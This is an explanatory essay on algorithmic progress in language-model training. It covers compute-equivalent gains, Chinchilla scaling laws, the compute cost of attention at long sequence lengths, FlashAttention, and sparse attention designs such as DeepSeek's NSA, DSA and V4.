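# Algorithmic efficiency gains in Transformer training and their place in AI forecasts

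## Compute, loss and the meaning of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the amount of computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs and training methods and, in the broad sense, from better training data. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months. If such a trend holds, many more companies will be able to afford to train a model in a few years that only a few can afford to train today, and the leading companies will be able to train better models on the chips they already own. Forecasters therefore use the rate to project prices, competition between developers and future capability. Their numbers depend on what they count as progress and what they hold fixed when measuring it.

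### Tokens, layers and two stages of training

A language model works on tokens, which are units of text, usually words or parts of words. The web collection used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) contained 16.2 billion words, which became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 per word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary (about 50,000 in that case) a probability of coming next.

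Most large language models are Transformers, a type of neural network introduced in 2017. A Transformer turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each with two parts. In the first part, attention, each token draws information from earlier ones. The layer scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, then adds a mix of the earlier tokens' lists, weighted by those scores, to the current token's list. The second part, the feed-forward network, handles each token's list separately. It multiplies the list by a large table of numbers, applies a simple non-linear step, and multiplies the result by another table. The entries in both parts' tables are the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the standard shape that Kaplan and colleagues describe, the feed-forward networks hold two-thirds of the parameters in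 the layers.

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token in a very large body of text. After every batch, an optimisation procedure slightly adjusts the parameters so that the true next token would have received a higher probability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the field's many other techniques as mostly ways of harnessing what pretraining produces. The most important of the later techniques is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or coding, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score.

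Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next token. The error for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 1.97 means the model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice among seven equally likely tokens, since e^1.97 is roughly 7.2. This value, e raised to the loss, is called the perplexity and carries the same information as the loss.

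Loss covers only pretraining, the first stage of training. Jared Kaplan, now chief science officer of Anthropic, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. An estimate of algorithmic progress based on loss alone leaves out such gains.

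### Counting operations

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on numbers with decimals. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues derive the 6 as follows. To produce a prediction, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards costs about twice as much, which adds four.

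For example, DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

The shortcut ignores the comparisons between tokens in attention, which take more compute as the sequence gets longer. This hardly mattered at the sequence lengths used at the time. In the Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues counted the operations in full for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut's estimates. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them N should be the number used per token, not the total.

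### From compute to loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, amount of data or training compute. The one that most later work builds on comes from Hoffmann and colleagues, who fitted it to more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the pretraining loss, and N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect predictor, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the added loss from the model's finite size, and B/D^β is the added loss from training on a finite amount of text. A and B set how large these two terms are, while the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as the model or the dataset grows.

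The first published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original figures and fitted the formula again. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, they found, and the paper had also rounded its exponents too coarsely. Their own fit is

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

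At Chinchilla's scale, the original constants implied that a developer should use about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20. Chinchilla's developers had already chosen that ratio using two other methods.

Putting Chinchilla's numbers into the corrected formula gives a size penalty of about 0.08 and a data penalty of about 0.075 on top of the floor of 1.82, for a loss of roughly 1.97. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, used about the same compute but divided it differently, with 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. Its size penalty is smaller (0.05), but its data penalty is much larger (0.13), so its loss is about 2.00. Most of the loss is the floor, which no method can lower, and small differences in the rest accompany visible differences in ability. With a loss only 0.03 lower, Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, including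 by more than seven percentage points on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The comparison is also a first example of algorithmic progress, since the better result came mostly from dividing the same compute better between model size and data.

The formula has held up fairly well. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the key results held under three ways of counting the original models' parameters. Researchers still fit the same five constants and use the 6ND estimate, as in *Amortizing Scaling Law Construction Costs* (2026). However, *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the effects of model size and data did not fully separate, so it also fitted a version that raises the sum of the two penalties to a further power. It seems best to treat the law as a good approximation within the range where it has been tested.

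### A curve that shifts left

Suppose a developer trains the best model it can at each of several compute budgets and plots loss against compute, with each step along the horizontal axis representing a tenfold increase. The curve slopes down to the right. If someone then finds a better method, reaching any given loss takes less compute, and the whole curve shifts left.

The compute-equivalent gain is the size of that shift, expressed as a factor. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, define it in four steps:

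1. Train a model with compute C by the old method and measure its performance.
2. Train another with the same compute C by the new method and measure that.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the second result.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Both methods must make the best use of their compute, or the comparison flatters the new one.

A developer can use a 3× gain in algorithmic efficiency either to save compute or to reach a lower loss. In a hypothetical example, the old method needs 3 × 10²² FLOP to reach a loss of 2.10 and 9 × 10²² FLOP to reach 2.05. With the new method, the developer can reach 2.10 with 1 × 10²² FLOP or 2.05 with 3 × 10²² FLOP. A small company that wants to copy an existing model will use the gain to save compute, and a leading laboratory will probably use it to reach a lower loss.

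Effective compute expresses the second use as a single number, the actual training compute multiplied by the accumulated compute-equivalent gain. The developer in the example performs 3 × 10²² operations and has an effective compute of 9 × 10²². If it also buys ten times as many operations, its effective compute becomes 30 times the original 3 × 10²². Forecasters like the measure because it puts spending, chips and algorithms on one scale.

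Some algorithmic changes help large training runs more than small ones, so progress does not always shift the curve of loss against compute leftward by the same amount at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with a hypothetical improvement worth 1.1× at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4× at 10²⁵ FLOP.

The size of a gain also depends on the test used to measure it. Davidson and colleagues looked at Toolformer, a model of 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge and mathematics, it beat GPT-3, which had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those benchmarks was above 20. On question answering, the comparison was with a model that had taken only 7 times as much. Neither figure means that Toolformer was as capable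 overall as a model trained with 20 or 7 times its compute, because more pretraining improves performance on nearly every task, not just those where a tool such as a calculator helps.

A method can reduce the compute needed to match an existing model without raising the abilities that a given amount of compute can produce at the frontier. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can greatly reduce the smaller model's training compute but requires the larger model to exist already. Epoch AI points out in a newsletter essay on software progress that if the largest training run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation lets developers reproduce that run's abilities with less compute but doesn't give anyone higher abilities for the same 10²⁵ FLOP. Catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a capability that some model already has, can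 therefore be faster than frontier progress, the gain from better methods at the highest level yet reached. A forecast of how soon others can copy today's best model needs the catch-up rate. Using that rate to predict how good the best model will be in three years is a mistake, or at least requires an extra assumption.

### Fewer operations, faster operations, cheaper operations

The compute-equivalent gain concerns the number of operations in a training run. Several other things make AI cheaper without changing that number, and people often call them all "efficiency".

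Software can shorten a training run by executing the same operations faster. For example, 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak would need 17 days for Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP if software kept them at 40% of that peak, and under 14 days at 50%. The shorter run costs less but uses the same number of operations. Lower-precision arithmetic has the same effect because chips can do it more quickly.

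Cheaper hardware lowers the price of each operation. A new generation of chips may perform twice as many operations per dollar, even if the model and its training method stay the same.

Making a finished model cheaper to run is different from making training more efficient. Each token that a model reads or writes takes about two operations per parameter, so Chinchilla, at a quarter of Gopher's size, needs about a quarter as much compute to run, although the two took about the same compute to train. Developers can also train a small model on far more text than is optimal under the scaling law, which uses more training compute but makes the model cheaper to run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 13× a year since 2023. That figure covers the use of models and doesn't measure progress in training.

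### An early measurement

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) of OpenAI made one of the first careful measurements of this kind, using image classifiers. Their fixed level of performance was the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in deep learning in 2012. To match it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a network had to include the correct label among its five best guesses 79.1% of the time. They trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that accuracy. For EfficientNet, the best of them, they used figures from its developers.

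By 2019 the count had fallen by a factor of 44, an estimated halving every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the rule that the number of components on a chip doubles every two years, would have given an 11-fold gain. EfficientNet needed 22 times fewer passes through the photographs than AlexNet, and each pass took half as many operations.

The 44× figure is sensitive to training schedules. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the same calculation would have given 30×. Small changes to the later networks' training schedules often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The rate of progress also varied by task. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to reach the same performance fell 61-fold in three years.

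They did not count gains from faster execution or cheaper hardware, which can be large. In a public contest to train an image classifier to a somewhat higher accuracy, entrants cut the cost from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a factor of 184. The number of operations needed to reach that accuracy had fallen only tenfold over four years. The rest of the saving came from factors such as better use of the chips, newer chips and lower cloud prices.

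Hernandez and Brown also gave an early definition of effective compute, as the amount of compute a developer would need to match today's results only by scaling up older methods. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and, by their measure, algorithms became 25 times more efficient. They multiplied the two to estimate that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this part of the paper speculative and thought the 25 was, if anything, too low, because measuring from AlexNet leaves out the advances that made AlexNet possible. They suggested fitting scaling laws to older methods to estimate how much compute those methods would have needed at sizes nobody had trained.

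## How much of the cost comes from long sequences

The 6ND estimate of training compute leaves out the comparisons between tokens in attention. Doubling the length of a sequence quadruples the number of token pairs, so these comparisons could in principle use more compute than any other part of training. Many researchers therefore try to reduce the compute that attention uses. How much this can save depends on attention's share of the operations, which has been small in most pretraining so far.

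### The cost of one layer

Take a standard Transformer layer that processes L tokens, each represented by a list of d numbers. L is the sequence length and d is the model's width. Multiplying all L lists by a table of d × d parameters takes 2Ld² operations, two per parameter and token. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) adds up the steps of the forward pass, the part of training in which the model makes its predictions:

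| Step | Operations |
|---|---|
| Compute a query, a key and a value for each token (three d × d tables) | 6Ld² |
| Multiply every query with every key to get the relevance scores | 2L²d |
| Mix the values, weighted by the scores | 2L²d |
| Multiply the result by an output table | 2Ld² |
| Feed-forward network (from d numbers to 4d and back) | 16Ld² |

For a sequence of L tokens and a model of width d, the matrix multiplications in one Transformer layer's forward pass take 24Ld² + 4L²d floating-point operations. The first term covers everything the layer does to each token separately, and the second covers attention between tokens.

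Causal masking lets each token draw only on earlier ones, which excludes about half of the pairs and reduces the second term to 2L²d. The ratio of this term to the rest is 2L²d / 24Ld², or L/(12d). The backward pass, which works out how to change the parameters, takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass for both terms, so the ratio is the same for training as a whole.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points out that Kaplan and colleagues assume the halving in their formula, while Hoffmann and colleagues count every pair. Two published figures for attention's share can therefore differ by a factor of almost two for the same model.

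### The ceiling on savings

If attention between tokens became entirely free, training would speed up by a factor of 1 + L/(12d), assuming that every operation takes equally long. This is a ceiling for any method that only makes attention cheaper, such as skipping token pairs. Merging tokens into shorter sequences can exceed it, because that also shrinks the first term. For a width of 4,096:

| Sequence length | Attention relative to the rest | Ceiling |
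|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.083 | 1.08× |
| 32,768 | 0.67 | 1.7× |
| 131,072 | 2.67 | 3.7× |
| 1,048,576 | 21.3 | 22× |

Suppose a developer trains on 95% of the tokens at the shortest of these lengths and on 5% at 131,072. The run takes 0.95 × 1.083 + 0.05 × 3.67 ≈ 1.21 times as many operations as it would if attention required none, so more efficient attention could reduce the total by a factor of at most about 1.21. The long stage has 5% of the tokens but takes about 15% of the operations and accounts for nearly two-thirds of the possible saving.

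Attention takes a smaller share of the operations in wider models and in those with larger feed-forward networks, such as the common design that uses three weight matrices instead of two. For that design, *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, part of the online training guide *How To Scale Your Model*, gives the ratio of attention operations to all others as L/(8d), or L/(16d) with the causal halving, where L is sequence length and d is width. Even without the halving, sequences in a model about 8,000 wide must reach 64,000 tokens before attention takes as many operations as everything else. In very narrow models, attention can take most of the operations. In *LONGER*, Chai, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate a share of about 91% for a recommendation system at ByteDance with a width of 32 and sequences of 2,048 user actions.

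### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. As in the 6ND estimate, only the parameters a token uses count, so the ratio of attention compute to the rest is L × a / P, where P is the number of parameters each token uses per layer. A layer divides its attention into parallel parts called heads, and a is their combined width. In the standard layer, a = d and P = 12d², which gives L/(12d) again.

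DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has a width of 4,096, like the example above. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each token passes through seven of the 257 experts in a layer. This uses about 176 million feed-forward parameters per token, compared with 134 million in a standard layer of this width, so the experts alone would leave the ratio roughly unchanged. But the model has 284 billion parameters in total. A standard model with as many parameters and the same 43 layers would be about 23,500 wide, and at 4,096 tokens its attention would add only 1.5% to the rest of the computation. At a given total size, attention therefore takes a larger share of the computation in mixture-of-experts models than in standard ones.

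The number and width of the attention heads can also change the ratio. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 64 heads of 512 numbers each. Their combined width is eight times that of the model, so each comparison takes eight times as much compute as in a standard layer. DeepSeek offsets this by compressing groups of earlier tokens into single entries, which leaves far fewer comparisons. The ceilings in the table apply to the standard layer, so a design like this one needs its own calculation.

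### Short sequences first, long ones late

The 95% to 5% split between short and long sequences is close to common practice. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), a paper on how developers format training text, reports that over 95% of pretraining tokens are in sequences of 8,192 tokens or fewer, and gives figures for Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, and the *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describe similar schedules.

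| Model | Short stage | Long stages | Share of tokens in long stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 15.6 trillion tokens at 8,192 | about 0.8 trillion | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 trillion at 4,096 | about 0.13 trillion | 0.8% |
| A.X K1 | 8.7 trillion at 4,096 | 0.6 trillion at 16K and 32K | 6.5% |
| GLM-5 | 27 trillion at 4K | 1 trillion at 32K, 0.5 trillion at 128K, 0.05 trillion at 200K | 5.4% |

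Most of the tokens in GLM-5's long stages are at the shortest of the three lengths. With this schedule, a standard model of width 4,096 would have a ceiling of about 1.16×. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes the same pattern. After pretraining at 8K, its developers trained on about 1.9 trillion more tokens, 1.1 trillion of them at 32K and most of the rest at 128K and 512K.

A few very long sequences can still take a lot of compute. The last pretraining phase in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) covered only 33 billion tokens, but 92% of its steps used sequences of about a million tokens. In a standard model of width 4,096, those steps would take as much compute as training on about 630 billion tokens at the short length. Nemotron 3 Ultra avoids much of this compute because it replaces many of its attention layers with layers that need less.

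Estimates based on sequence length can also overstate the compute used in training. Developers often fill a long sequence with several unrelated short documents, and many add a mask that stops tokens from drawing on other documents. If the software skips the masked pairs of tokens, a sequence of 65,536 tokens made up of 16 equal documents takes no more compute than 16 separate sequences of 4,096. This probably matters a good deal, since long documents are scarce. In the long-context stage of Olmo 3, an open model, about two-thirds of the data was the ordinary mix of short documents, according to *The Announcement Carries the Cue*.

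DeepSeek-V4 departs from the usual schedule. Its developers started with sequences of 4K tokens and moved to 16K, 64K and finally a million. For the Flash version, they compared all token pairs during the first trillion of 32 trillion training tokens. They switched to sparse attention on reaching 64K and kept it for most of the training, so most of the tokens came in sequences of at least 64K. At that length, the ceiling for a standard layer of width 4,096 is 2.3×. Other runs have low ceilings partly because their developers kept sequences short to limit the compute used for attention. When attention needs less compute, they may use the saving to train on longer sequences.

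### Reinforcement learning, agents and the key-value cache

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training material and may write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering a mathematics problem. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, also has to process the files, search results and error messages that the tools return. There may be few short sequences to lower attention's average share of the computation. In a standard model of width 4,096, attention between tokens takes 57% of the operations at 65,536 tokens.

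Developers prepare for reinforcement learning by training on longer sequences in earlier stages. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of a coding agent continued pretraining an existing model on code before reinforcement learning. They spent most of this pretraining compute at a sequence length of 32K tokens, then extended the length to 256K.

Generation adds a cost that the operation count does not show. A model generates one token at a time, and each new token needs the keys and values of all earlier ones. To avoid computing these again at every step, the software stores them in the key-value cache. Its size is

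tokens × layers × numbers stored per token and layer × bytes per number

For each token, GLM-5 stores a compressed form of the keys and values, which takes 576 numbers in each of its 80 layers. At two bytes per number, this cache takes up about 92 kilobytes per token. A sequence of 202,752 tokens, the longest in GLM-5's later training, needs about 18.7 gigabytes, before counting anything stored for its sparse attention. An Nvidia A100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory could hold four caches of that size, with no room left for the model. Without compression, the cache would be far larger. How To Scale Your Model gives the example of a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192 that stores a full key and value for every token, about 23 times as many numbers per token as GLM-5 stores.

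The chip also has to read the cache again for every new token. At the A100's top memory speed of about 2 terabytes per second, reading 18.7 gigabytes takes more than nine milliseconds, during which the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle. Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Native Sparse Attention* that memory speed limits generation, while arithmetic speed limits ordinary training, because in training the chip processes all tokens of a sequence together and does a lot of arithmetic with each number it loads. They estimate that attention accounts for 70–80% of the delay when a model generates text with 64,000 tokens of context.

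Developers can reduce the computation and memory that long sequences require by comparing fewer tokens or storing less about each one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger version of DeepSeek-V4, does both. At a million tokens, its cache is a tenth the size of its predecessor's, and generating a token takes 27% as many operations. These savings also make it cheaper to process customers' long inputs.

Uneven lengths waste more time. If a training system waits for every attempt in a batch to finish, one long agent task delays work on all the chips. Zhipu AI found that this left its chips idle for long periods, so for GLM-5 it separated generation from training so both could run at once. An estimate of savings based on pretraining alone will therefore be too low for a developer who spends much of the budget on reinforcement learning.

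### FlashAttention

Moving data can also slow training itself. A chip has a large main memory and a much smaller but faster memory next to the arithmetic units. On the A100, the fast memory is roughly ten times as fast but holds only 192 kilobytes for each of the chip's 108 processors. Standard attention writes the whole L × L table of scores to main memory, reads it back to turn the scores into weights, then writes the weights and reads them back to mix the values. At 131,072 tokens, one table takes 34 gigabytes at two bytes per score, and each head in each layer has its own.

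Dao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *FlashAttention*, found a way to get the same result without ever storing the table:

1. Divide the queries, keys and values into blocks that fit into the fast memory.
2. Load one block of keys and values and one block of queries, and compute the scores between them.
3. For each query, keep the highest score so far, a running sum of the weights and a partial mix of the values.
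4. When a later block contains a higher score, rescale the old sum and the old mix to match, then add the new block's contribution.
5. After the last block, divide the mix by the sum and write only the result, along with the highest score and the sum, to main memory.
6. In the backward pass, compute the scores again block by block instead of reading them from memory.

The fourth step makes the method exact. The weight of a score is e raised to that score, divided by the sum of all such terms. To avoid overflow, the software first subtracts the highest score from every score. Suppose the first block contains the scores 1 and 2. The running sum is e⁻¹ + e⁰ ≈ 1.368. The next block contains the score 4, which raises the highest score by 2, so the software multiplies the old sum by e⁻² to get 0.185, then adds the new term e⁰ = 1 to get 1.185. Computing the sum over all three scores at once gives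 the same number.

Dao and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of attention on an A100 for GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI model from 2019, with sequences of 1,024 tokens:

| | Standard attention | FlashAttention |
|---|---|---|
| Operations (billions) | 66.6 | 75.2 |
| Data moved to and from main memory (gigabytes) | 40.3 | 4.4 |
| Time (milliseconds) | 41.7 | 7.3 |

FlashAttention was almost six times as fast even though it performed 13% more operations. The extra operations come from computing the attention scores a second time. For this reason, *FlashAttention-3* (2024) counts five large matrix multiplications in the backward pass instead of four.

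A measure based on FLOP misses FlashAttention's speedup, as it does any gain from faster execution. By operation count, FlashAttention has a compute-equivalent gain slightly below 1, and the 6ND estimate does not change. The ceiling of 1 + L/(12d) depends on the assumption that all operations take equally long. For GPT-2 at 1,024 tokens, the ceiling is about 1.1×, yet Dao and colleagues used FlashAttention to train GPT-2 up to three times as fast as existing software did.

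Later versions have narrowed but not closed the gap between operation counts and running time. *FlashAttention-2* (2023) skips the blocks that causal masking rules out, which makes attention 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast, a little short of the twofold gain the operation count implies. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) reaches 71% of the peak speed of Nvidia's B200 chip. The B200 multiplies matrices about twice as fast as its predecessor, the H100, but is no faster at computing exponentials, which attention needs for every weight. On such chips, an operation in attention can still take longer than one in the feed-forward network, so cutting operations from attention can save somewhat more time than the operation count suggests.

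## Sparse attention

In full attention, each token draws on every earlier token in the sequence, but most of those tokens get a weight close to zero. Sparse attention saves computation by letting each token attend to only a chosen subset of the earlier ones. If the subset has k tokens, attention between tokens takes 4Lkd operations in one layer's forward pass, where L is the sequence length and d the model's width. Full attention takes 2L²d, because each token has about L/2 earlier tokens on average. With 131,072 tokens and a subset of 2,048, sparse attention needs 32 times fewer operations. Choosing the subset with little computation is difficult, because finding the most relevant tokens seems to require scoring all of them.

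The earliest designs avoided the problem by fixing the subset in advance. In a sequence of length L, *Generating Long Sequences with Sparse Transformers* (Child, Gray and colleagues, 2019) had one attention head cover roughly the last √L positions and another cover every √L-th position. This connects any two positions in two steps, with computation proportional to L√L. The strides suited images, where they line up with rows of pixels, but could fail on text, so for text the paper instead used a few fixed positions in each block to pass on a summary of it. *Longformer* (Beltagy, Peters and Cohan, 2020) combined a sliding window of nearby tokens with a few global tokens, such as the words of a question. Global tokens attend to the whole sequence, and every other token attends to them. Computation then grows only in proportion to the length. *Big Bird* (Zaheer, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2020)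 added randomly chosen tokens. Without global tokens, its model scored 85.1 on a reading test where full attention scored 88.5. The paper also proved that for some simple tasks any sufficiently sparse pattern needs many more layers than full attention does.

Fixed patterns take no account of what the text contains. More recent designs choose a different subset for each token, depending on its content.

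### Native Sparse Attention

Native Sparse Attention (NSA), the design by Yuan and colleagues at DeepSeek, combines three kinds of attention. For each token, an NSA layer works as follows, with the settings from their main experiment:

1. **Compression.** A small network turns the keys of 32 consecutive tokens into a single summary key, and does the same for their values. A new group starts every 16 tokens, so the groups overlap. The current token attends to all the summaries.
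2. **Selection.** The weights from the first step already indicate which parts of the text are relevant. The layer adds them up over blocks of 64 tokens and keeps 16 blocks, always including the first block of the sequence and the two most recent. The token then attends to all 1,024 tokens in these blocks individually.
3. **Window.** The token attends to the last 512 tokens, using a separate set of keys and values.
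4. **Gate.** Another small network computes three numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token. The layer multiplies the three results by these numbers and adds them up.

The window has its own keys and values because nearby words are the easiest to learn from. Without separate keys and values, the model could come to rely mostly on nearby words during training, and the other two parts would learn little.

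A token with 65,536 others before it attends to about 4,096 summaries, 1,024 selected tokens and 512 recent ones, for a total of 5,632 entries, or 11.6 times fewer than with full attention. The number of summaries still grows by one for every 16 tokens, so total computation remains quadratic in sequence length, but with a much smaller coefficient.

Selecting whole blocks suits graphics chips, which read neighbouring memory addresses much faster than scattered ones and have matrix units that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. If a layer selected 1,024 individual tokens from all over the sequence, the chip would have to fetch them separately and could not easily use FlashAttention's block-by-block procedure. NSA also makes 16 heads share the same keys, values and selected blocks, so the chip loads each block once and uses it for 16 queries. If each head selected its own blocks, the chip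 would have to load all of them. Selecting blocks probably loses little accuracy, because high attention weights tend to cluster. Yuan and colleagues saw this clustering when they plotted the weights of a model trained with full attention.

The main experiment compared full attention with NSA in two mixture-of-experts models, each with 27 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are used for each token. Both models trained on 270 billion tokens in 8K-token sequences and then trained further on 32K-token sequences. For the mathematics test, both also trained on 10 billion tokens of worked reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model.

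| Test (scores out of 100) | Full attention | NSA |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine general benchmarks | 44.3 | 45.6 |
| LongBench, a set of tasks on long documents | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer | 4.6 | 12.1 |
| AIME 2024, with up to 16,384 tokens per answer | 9.2 | 14.6 |

The gate may explain why NSA does better than full attention even though it skips most comparisons. *SSA* (Shen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis by Qiu and colleagues that attributed NSA's gains to gating rather than sparsity. According to *Gated Sparse Attention* (2026), the same analysis found that adding gates to ordinary attention cut the share of attention going to the first token from 47% to under 5% and allowed higher learning rates. A fairer comparison would have given the full-attention model a gate too. The NSA experiment still shows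 that NSA can match ordinary full attention at this scale.

With 65,536 tokens on A100 chips, NSA's attention was up to 9.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 6.0 times as fast in the backward pass. The forward speedup is about what you would expect from counting operations. On average, a token has 32,768 others before it and NSA covers about 3,584 entries, a ratio of 9.1. Yuan and colleagues also give a speedup of 11.6 for generation, but they calculated it from the amount of memory the chip has to read rather than timing it.

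All three speedups are for attention alone, and most of the pretraining used much shorter sequences. At 8K, the average token attends to about 1,800 entries with NSA, compared with 4,096 with full attention. The model has unusually wide attention for its size, so full attention at this length takes about 0.8 times as many operations as the rest of the model. By this count, NSA would reduce the total operations in the 8K stage by a factor of only about 1.3.

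### DeepSeek Sparse Attention

DeepSeek took a different approach in its next released design. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA), which selects individual tokens with the help of a small extra component, the indexer. The indexer gives each earlier token s a score for the current token t:

I(t,s) = Σⱼ w(t,j) × max(0, q(t,j) · k(s))

Here j runs over the indexer's heads. Each head has a short query q(t,j), and all heads share one short key k(s) for the earlier token. The score is the sum of the matches between each query and the key, with negative matches set to zero and each head weighted by w(t,j), which depends on the current token. The layer applies ordinary attention to the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores. All the main attention heads use the same stored entry for each selected token, so the chip loads each scattered entry only once.

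DeepSeek did not train this model from scratch. It started from DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a finished full-attention model that could already handle 128K tokens, and adapted it in two stages:

1. For 1,000 steps, or 2.1 billion tokens, the model kept full attention and only the indexer learned. The training target was the main attention's own weights, summed over all heads, so the indexer learned to predict which tokens full attention would use.
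2. For 15,000 steps, or 943.7 billion tokens, the model used only the selected tokens, and all its parameters adapted to the change. The indexer continued to learn from the attention weights within the selection, while the rest of the model learned from next-token prediction.

The indexer needs its own training target because keeping or dropping a token is a yes-or-no choice, which provides no gradient for ordinary training. The second stage was large, with about 6% as many tokens as DeepSeek-V3's main pretraining, all in sequences of 128K tokens.

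DeepSeek found no substantial drop in performance on short or long tasks. Users of ChatbotArena, a site where people compare answers from two models, rated the old version and the sparse version about equally. On AA-LCR, an outside test of reasoning over long documents, the sparse version scored four points higher.

DSA makes the main attention linear in the sequence length, but the indexer still compares every pair of tokens. To see how much this matters, take the head sizes of DeepSeek-V4-Flash: 64 indexer heads of 128 numbers and 64 main heads of 512. An indexer comparison takes two operations per number, or 16,384 in total. A comparison in the main attention takes four, two for the score and two for mixing in the value, or 131,072 in total. In a sequence of 131,072 tokens, the average token has about 65,536 others before it, which gives these counts for the forward pass of one layer:

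| | Entries compared per token | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 65,536 | 8.6 billion |
| DSA: indexer | 65,536 | 1.07 billion |
| DSA: attention to selected tokens | 2,048 | 0.27 billion |

DSA takes 6.4 times fewer operations, and the indexer accounts for 80% of those that remain. Longer sequences don't increase the reduction much further. Each indexer comparison takes an eighth as many operations as one in the main attention, so the reduction can't exceed a factor of eight, however few tokens the layer selects. The saving in time can be larger because the indexer uses 8-bit numbers, which chips process faster.

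### What DeepSeek-V4 changed

*DeepSeek-V4* reduces the quadratic part by compressing the sequence before selecting from it. The model alternates between two types of attention layer. The first, Compressed Sparse Attention, merges every four tokens into one entry. The indexer scores these entries, and the layer keeps the 512 with the highest scores in the Flash version, or 1,024 in the larger Pro version. The second, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries. Both types also attend to the last 128 tokens in uncompressed form. Otherwise a token could not attend to its nearest neighbours when they belong to a group that is not yet complete.

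For the last token of a 1,048,576-token sequence, full attention with V4-Flash's head sizes would take about 137 billion operations per layer. The first type of layer takes 4.4 billion, about 31 times fewer, with nearly all of them in the indexer. The second type takes 1.1 billion, about 126 times fewer. Both counts still grow in proportion to the number of earlier tokens, so the total for a sequence is still quadratic in its length. Removing the quadratic term requires a different mechanism, such as layers with a fixed-size memory.

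DeepSeek also lowered the indexer's precision to 4-bit numbers. With all the changes, V4-Flash needs 10% as many operations as DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate a token with a million tokens of context, and its key-value cache is 7% as large. Part of the saving in operations comes from the model's smaller size, since it uses 13 billion parameters per token instead of 37 billion. V4-Flash also beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on most benchmarks before post-training, but it had new data and a new optimiser, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of attention alone.

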